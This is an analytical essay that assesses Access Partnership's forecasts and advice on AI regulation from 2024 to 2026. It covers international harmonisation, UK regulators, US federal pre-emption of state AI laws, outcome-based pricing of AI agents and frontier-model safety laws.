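Access Partnership expected "various harmonisation workstreams", rather than a single law, to "gradually circle toward a global consensus". It cited the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries had agreed 11 guiding principles, the Bletchley Declaration, and guidelines on secure AI development backed by 16 or 18 countries (the article gives both figures). The US had also published a crosswalk mapping Singapore's AI Verify to the risk management framework of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and had begun talks with Japan on another. A forthcoming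 ASEAN guide was reportedly similar to the NIST framework.

AI Verify and the NIST framework are both voluntary, so neither government had to give up a rule to produce the crosswalk. The same is true of the G7 principles and the ASEAN guide. This kind of progress is real but easy to make, and it was poor evidence that governments would agree on anything binding.

President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on 20 January 2025, and the following month the US and the UK declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. Mok reads the US action plan of July 2025 as showing limited interest in international cooperation. The plan also proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the NIST framework, to which Singapore had matched its own.

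Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a report from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, conclude that international summits and partnerships support discussion but do not lead to binding agreements, and that most regions have chosen light-touch regulation. Governments may therefore be converging on imposing fewer duties rather than on the common standard that Access Partnership had in mind. The firm's forecast of a consensus had not come true by December 2026, although the word "gradually" lets it say that the consensus is still on the way.

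### Public-sector safeguards and the courts

Access Partnership predicted that the safeguards governments were adopting for their own use of AI would be mandatory in the private sector by the end of 2024. It observed that rules for public agencies met far less resistance than rules for companies. Australia was preparing safeguards for government use, Japan had a draft agreement on generative AI in its agencies, New Zealand had issued guidance, and the US order directed federal agencies to use AI safely. The firm expected officials to learn from this experience and regulators to gain confidence.

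The forecast did not come true in any of the four countries. Japan's law came five months late and is mostly encouragement, and the US order was revoked within three weeks of the deadline. Simpson and colleagues describe a broader trend of softening limits on AI in the name of competition. The firm's own evidence should have made it more cautious. A minister can instruct civil servants without asking companies for anything, so rules for government pass easily. Extending them to business brings back all the opponents who had stalled the general bills in Australia and South Korea.

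The article also forecast that 2024 would bring more definitions of responsibility and the first court cases tying levels of liability to roles in the value chain. The definitions came, but mostly later and in a form that Access Partnership had criticised. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, South Korea's law applies to "AI developers and AI deployers", the two-way split that Access Partnership thought too simple. The IAPP found that the statute had "scant detail" on which companies in the supply chain each duty binds, leaving the matter to a decree and guidelines. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further in at least one respect, listing development, provision, deployment and use as separate activities.

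In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday, a hiring software supplier, to proceed. The judge accepted that a supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its product. This fits the forecast quite well, but the ruling didn't settle who was liable or for how much. Access Partnership never specified what would count, so the forecast is hard to judge as a success or a failure.

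### Checking old forecasts

Goswami and colleagues open their report by marking the previous year's predictions. Each of the 11 has a stated level of confidence, a verdict and an explanation. By their own account, six held, four partly held and one failed. The failed prediction was that the Indian government's subsidised computing power would go underused, but demand was sufficient. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as only two of the five high-confidence predictions held in full, against four of the six moderate-confidence ones. They may have marked their own work leniently, but readers can check each verdict and decide how much to trust the next set of predictions.

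The German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Technology Policy Pipeline 2024* includes a section on what its team got right and wrong about 2023. Access Partnership's January 2024 article has no such review. It doesn't report what became of the EU-US roadmap on AI standards that the firm had highlighted in *Tech Policy Trends 2023*, or mention that the firm had predicted the opposite about the AI Act in 2022. The firm was sensible to change its mind, but clients would have learned more from an explanation than from the new forecast.

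### The UK

On 6 February 2024, the UK government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper. It continued to rely on existing regulators and non-binding principles, but suggested that the most capable models might face separate obligations. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2024), written the same day, judged that the government's attempt to create an alternative to the EU's model had limited chances of success.

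The alert's section on regulators is headed "Many chefs in an under-funded kitchen". The government had offered £10 million to prepare regulators and train their staff, and wanted key regulators to publish their plans by 30 April. Companies feared that the regulators would produce competing and overlapping rules. Ministers promised a steering committee and a central function to prevent this, but Access Partnership doubted that the money and time were enough. It also saw little help for small companies. It wrote that the approach would ultimately have to produce enough growth to outweigh a "ponderous regulatory framework", although the measures were voluntary and had £10 million in funding.

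The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), an independent research body, was more favourable to ministers on one point, crediting them with strengthening an "initially light-touch approach" as general-purpose systems emerged. Access Partnership had mentioned this change only in passing.

In July 2024, the new UK government promised to legislate for the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published the results of a year-long inquiry in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation.

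This supports the concern in the alert about too many regulators. Access Partnership feared that companies would face the same duty twice, while the committee found that gaps between regulators could leave people harmed by AI systems without redress. It heard evidence, for instance, of software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

Funding may also have been a smaller problem than limited legal powers, which a larger budget would not change. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators have no power to test an AI system before release or to block a dangerous one, and developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. The inquiry wasn't designed to find out whether the UK's approach attracted investment, so the alert's question about growth remains open.

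The committee's view of responsibility was close to the firm's value-chain argument. It found that large developers pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that these organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to fall on "those who are best able to do so", with due diligence that depends on each company's role and the seriousness of the risk.

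The committee's other proposals go well beyond Access Partnership's article. They include prior approval for high-risk systems, a single statutory regulator, and a ban on developing very powerful AI that could escape human control. The alert ended by suggesting that a future UK government might prove Brussels right about who really regulates technology. So far only the committee has moved in that direction, by recommending the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the new duties.

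The government had two months, until 14 November 2026, to reply. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), signed by representatives of ten organisations and published on 1 December, complained that the government had missed the deadline and still not replied.

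## 2025 and 2026: light-touch regulation, US policy and AI agents

A month after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, Access Partnership released its forecasts for the following year, *Tech Policy Trends 2025*. The regional chapter covers Saudi Arabia, the US, Europe, Latin America and Asia. In its summary of the chapter, the firm correctly predicted that deregulation and "selective investments" would drive US technology policy. According to the summary, Saudi Arabia was seeking global influence while dealing with economic problems, and European businesses were responding to the AI Act in ways that might shape global standards. Asia's AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models, were setting "global benchmarks". In Latin America, rules for AI, 5G and financial technology were "laying the foundation for digital transformation".

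Most of these describe how things stood, so there is little to check. The line on Latin America is interesting because it treats regulation as helping a digital economy grow. Access Partnership (2024) also presented the report as a guide to AI's opportunities and risks, but its advice to Washington a few weeks later had a different emphasis.

### Advice to the new administration

In Access Partnership's *A Digital Manifesto* (2025), published that January, the firm set out twelve priorities for President Trump's first hundred days. Four of them bear on how governments regulate AI:

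- a federal AI strategy to promote innovation, adoption and responsible use, with more money for innovation agencies and AI institutes
- trade policies that reduce non-tariff barriers to US digital exports
- a light-touch framework for consumer privacy, agreed with Congress
- a "pro-innovation, sector-specific" regulatory environment for AI, quantum computing and blockchain

The other priorities include chips, critical minerals, broadband and training. The firm wanted an agenda that "meets the strategic objectives of the US tech sector". It quoted three unnamed technology company executives in support, but no regulators or consumer groups. Although its headquarters are in London, it warned of damage to "our technological ecosystem".

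An opinion piece in the same series, Access Partnership's *Strengthening US Global AI Leadership*, expands on the first priority. It is undated but mentions Trump's first order on AI, so it came out in late January 2025 or later. The firm recommended a national strategy to defend the US lead and increase American companies' share of the global AI market. It wanted the US to work with allies on chip supply chains, data flows, and the money and talent needed for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It also called for more public research funding and more energy for data centres.

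### The argument from China and the EU

Access Partnership argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology, a country that leads in it may soon gain an advantage in many other industries. It said China was catching up through state-led investment, citing the AI developer DeepSeek as an example, while the EU had taken a "regulatory-centric approach". It concluded that the US needed an AI ecosystem that was "independent, pro-innovation, and light touch", so that "democratic and market-driven AI" would succeed over state-driven AI.

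The rivalry with China is real, but it is a much better reason to spend on research and electricity than to regulate lightly. DeepSeek rose while China's binding rules on generative AI were in force, so its rise is poor evidence that such rules hold a country back. It's fair to object that China exempts research from those rules and supports its industry in other ways, but this suggests that the design of the rules matters more than how few there are.

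The comparison with the EU is even weaker. Most of the AI Act did not yet apply in early 2025, and the firm named no European company that had fallen behind competitors because of it. It also did not estimate what AI rules were costing companies in the US.

A better argument for light-touch regulation is that governments that legislate early may have to start again. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The EU postponed its high-risk rules at the last moment. Companies that prepared early for either law probably wasted some effort. But waiting harms other people, such as job applicants whom a faulty hiring tool rejects in the meantime.

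Critics also dispute that regulation was the obstacle. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, observes that the vast majority of efforts labelled AI safety had been voluntary and led by industry. Companies such as Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, set or helped to set many of the safety validation standards at the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. AI Now also recalls a 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris, then vice president, described people already harmed by inaccurate or discriminatory AI.

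AI Now Institute's point about who led the safety work is a problem for anyone who asked Washington for lighter regulation in 2025, because there was very little binding federal AI regulation to relax. But the point doesn't show how much a particular rule would reduce innovation. Nor does industry involvement prove that a standard is weak, since developers often know best how their models fail.

### Sector-specific rules and market share

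In February 2024 the firm doubted that the UK could regulate AI through its existing regulators. Less than a year later it recommended sector-specific rules to the US government, without explaining what had changed.

The most charitable explanation is that Access Partnership had objected to how the UK was carrying out the idea. British regulators had little money or time to prepare, whereas several US agencies had long experience of AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, had spent years authorising medical devices that use AI. A federal strategy might also have provided the coordination that the firm found lacking in the UK. But the firm asked for more money for innovation agencies, not for regulators, and it didn't say who would settle disputes between regulators.

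Sector-specific rules also fit badly with the firm's argument that whoever manages a model's training should deal with bias. In the earlier example of the bank with the biased chatbot, US banking regulators can investigate the bank under lending laws much older than generative AI, but they have far less power over the company that trained the model. A system built on sector regulators would leave much of that company's duty unenforced.

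The firm has also professed fairness and access for everyone, yet it wanted Washington to increase US companies' market share. These aims can be compatible. Lower trade barriers give buyers abroad more products to choose from, and a paper written for one government will naturally focus on that government's interests. Still, although everyone's use of AI can grow at once, US companies can gain market share only if other companies lose it. Some of those companies are in countries whose governments the firm also hopes to advise, and the "non-tariff barriers" could include AI rules that those governments wrote.

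Access Partnership's message again varied by audience in early 2026. In its summary of a Washington event that January, the firm noted that Chinese models were popular in some regions and called a stronger "US AI stack" (chips, models and software) essential to competing there. Six weeks later, after a summit in New Delhi, it published *From Principles to Practice* (2026), which has a different message for developing countries. The article says that a few frontier economies no longer monopolised AI leadership, and it recommends "modular governance" that protects national priorities while staying interoperable with other countries' systems. Consultancies normally adapt their advice to the audience, but a reader of only one of these pieces would have a poor idea of the firm's overall position.

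### Washington and the states

Federal policy then moved largely in the direction the firm had recommended, although there is no evidence that the firm caused this. Many technology companies wanted the same policies.

In February 2025, the White House asked for public comments on an AI Action Plan. Access Partnership's *White House Seeks Input on AI Action Plan* (2025) correctly described the request as a shift towards "less regulation and greater private sector autonomy", and the firm offered to help organisations draft their comments. The plan came out on 23 July. The next day, Access Partnership's *President Trump Launches AI Action Plan 2025* (2025) explained that the administration had moved away from risk-based governance and AI safety but kept similar provisions on testing, standards and national security. The plan also proposed exporting American AI in "full-stack" packages of hardware,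 models, software, applications and standards.

The alert is a clear summary, but it leaves out state laws, which were already the main dispute in US AI policy. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from the president's budget bill. According to *The unfinished state AI regulation debate*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Senator Ted Cruz had tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years and exempting state laws on children's online safety and copyright enforcement. The deal collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. The Action Plan then directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding.

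The moratorium was an attempt at *pre-emption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. After it failed, the president tried to put pressure on states by executive order. The order of 11 December 2025 worked in three ways:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Department of Commerce had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and those it should refer to the task force.
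- Agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with AI laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them. States with "onerous" laws would also lose part of their federal broadband money.

Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes the review and the funding conditions in detail. None of this repealed a state law. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), a note to clients, another law firm, Gibson Dunn, expected little practical effect in the short and medium term and advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

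That was good advice, because the order hadn't stopped state legislators. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 100 existing laws in 40 states and, by one tally, more than 1,500 bills under consideration. The number of bills exaggerates the burden on companies, since most bills fail and many laws are narrow.

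In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further in July by seeking comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Colorado had already replaced its Act with a law based on notifying consumers, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

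Congress had still not passed a pre-emption law by late November 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate organisations that use AI, so Colorado could keep rules for a bank that uses a chatbot.

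On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", which would set a common minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place, so companies would still have to check every state's laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members want heavier regulation but would need to get it past a president who favours a light touch. He sees this as an opening for a modest federal law.

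Federal regulation has been light-touch so far, with few duties on AI companies, but states have imposed some of their own. Access Partnership's manifesto asked for a federal strategy, which can't override state statutes, and the firm did not ask Congress for an AI law that could.

Web searches found no note by Access Partnership on the December order, the Colorado law or pre-emption. The dozen most recent titles on the firm's publications page in late February 2026 covered subjects such as Egypt's data protection rules and South Korean beauty exporters, but none was on US state laws. The firm knew that the issue mattered, because it had warned in 2023 of a patchwork of state laws, and it may advise clients on the subject privately.

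Access Partnership's *The AI pricing shift and what it means for your business* (September 2026) makes the omission look worse. It cites the FTC's July announcement as evidence that the agency will act against unsupported claims about AI performance, but doesn't mention that the same proposal challenges state AI laws, which a company operating in Colorado would want to know.

### Paying AI agents by result

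That article is otherwise one of the firm's more useful pieces. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and vendors that charge only when an agent succeeds. Sierra and Fin, which sell customer-service agents, charge when their agents resolve a case without human help. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, guarantees customers up to $10 million in credits if the agent's work is worth less than they paid.

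Access Partnership attributes the change to thin profits. It cites press reports that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Leading software companies have usually kept more than 60%. The firm says margins are "under pressure" in all four of its examples, but they rose sharply at the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai's margin on selling model access went from 3.3% to 18.9%.

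The firm argues that payment by result works only for tasks with high success rates, because the vendor pays for computing whether or not the agent succeeds. The vendor's average computing cost per paid result is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the fee is $1, the vendor spends about 10.5 cents per paid result at a 95% success rate. At 66%, the rate the firm cites from Stanford's AI Index for agents operating a computer, it spends about 15 cents. That still leaves a large profit, so computing costs alone don't explain why vendors would avoid harder tasks. The damage a failed attempt can do is probably a bigger reason, since an agent that makes half of a set of changes to a payroll system may leave days of work for someone else.

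An agent's work may involve a model provider, a tool supplier, a software platform and the business that deploys it, which raises the question of who is responsible. The firm reports that a May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority divided the value chain into nine kinds of actor, a much finer division than in Singapore's 2023 guidelines. The authority concluded that existing law on contracts, negligence and defective products could probably deal with many disputes, but that claimants would struggle to prove who caused the harm and that it was foreseeable.

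The firm also mentions the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to AI products from December 2026, meaning an injured person does not have to prove that the producer was careless. But individuals can claim compensation under the directive for harms such as injury and damaged property, so it would not help a company that paid for poor customer service.

On competition, Access Partnership warns that software companies may charge customers extra to give outside AI agents access to the customers' own data. The firm compares this with practices that regulators have investigated in app stores and search engines, where a dominant company uses its position in one market to gain an advantage in another. It advises customers to negotiate these terms before they depend on the product.

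Its other practical advice is that companies should define success and failure in writing, work out where they sit in the value chain and pay for independent checks of an agent's performance. But a contract between two companies protects only them. If the bank pays its chatbot vendor for each complaint closed without human help, a customer who gives up in frustration may count as a success. The bank could write a better definition of success, but the customer has no say in it.

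The firm expects contract terms like these to become industry norms and eventually reference points for regulators. "Whoever defines those terms first has outsized influence later", it writes, presenting this as an opportunity. AI Now makes much the same observation about companies helping to write safety standards, but as a criticism.

### Severe risks from frontier models

Access Partnership has written little about the risk that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. It reported the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and included safety institutes in its 2025 forecasts. However, web searches found no note on California's SB 53, the first US state law on such risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law requires the most advanced developers to publish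 safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and extend protections for whistleblowers. It also sets up a way to report serious incidents.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Three weeks later, Access Partnership held an event in London on how AI governance was changing. Its *India AI Impact Summit 2026* described governance as "evolving" from reducing catastrophic risk to assessing social and economic effects. The event's programme included corporate accountability in frontier AI, but the firm's summary of the discussion doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The firm's February article on the New Delhi summit described a move away from "hypothetical discussions of risk and ethics", though it also asked how governments were tracking harm to children.

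This is a poor description of legislation, though it may be a fair one of international summits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that state and international rules for frontier AI increasingly share four elements: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nearly all of these rules also require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft.

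Even the Trump administration has moved partway toward oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents an executive order of 2 June 2026 as a measure for both innovation and cybersecurity. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the order sets up a voluntary framework that could give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden thinks this could become a basis for stronger federal oversight. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published that September, advocacy groups asked the White House to publish its review framework so that Congress could use it when writing a law.

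Few of the firm's readers build frontier models, which may explain its lack of interest. But many depend on these models, and a 30-day review could delay a product a company has already promised its customers. Sector-specific rules are also least suited to this kind of risk, because a general-purpose model can cause harm in any industry and no single sector regulator is responsible for it before release.
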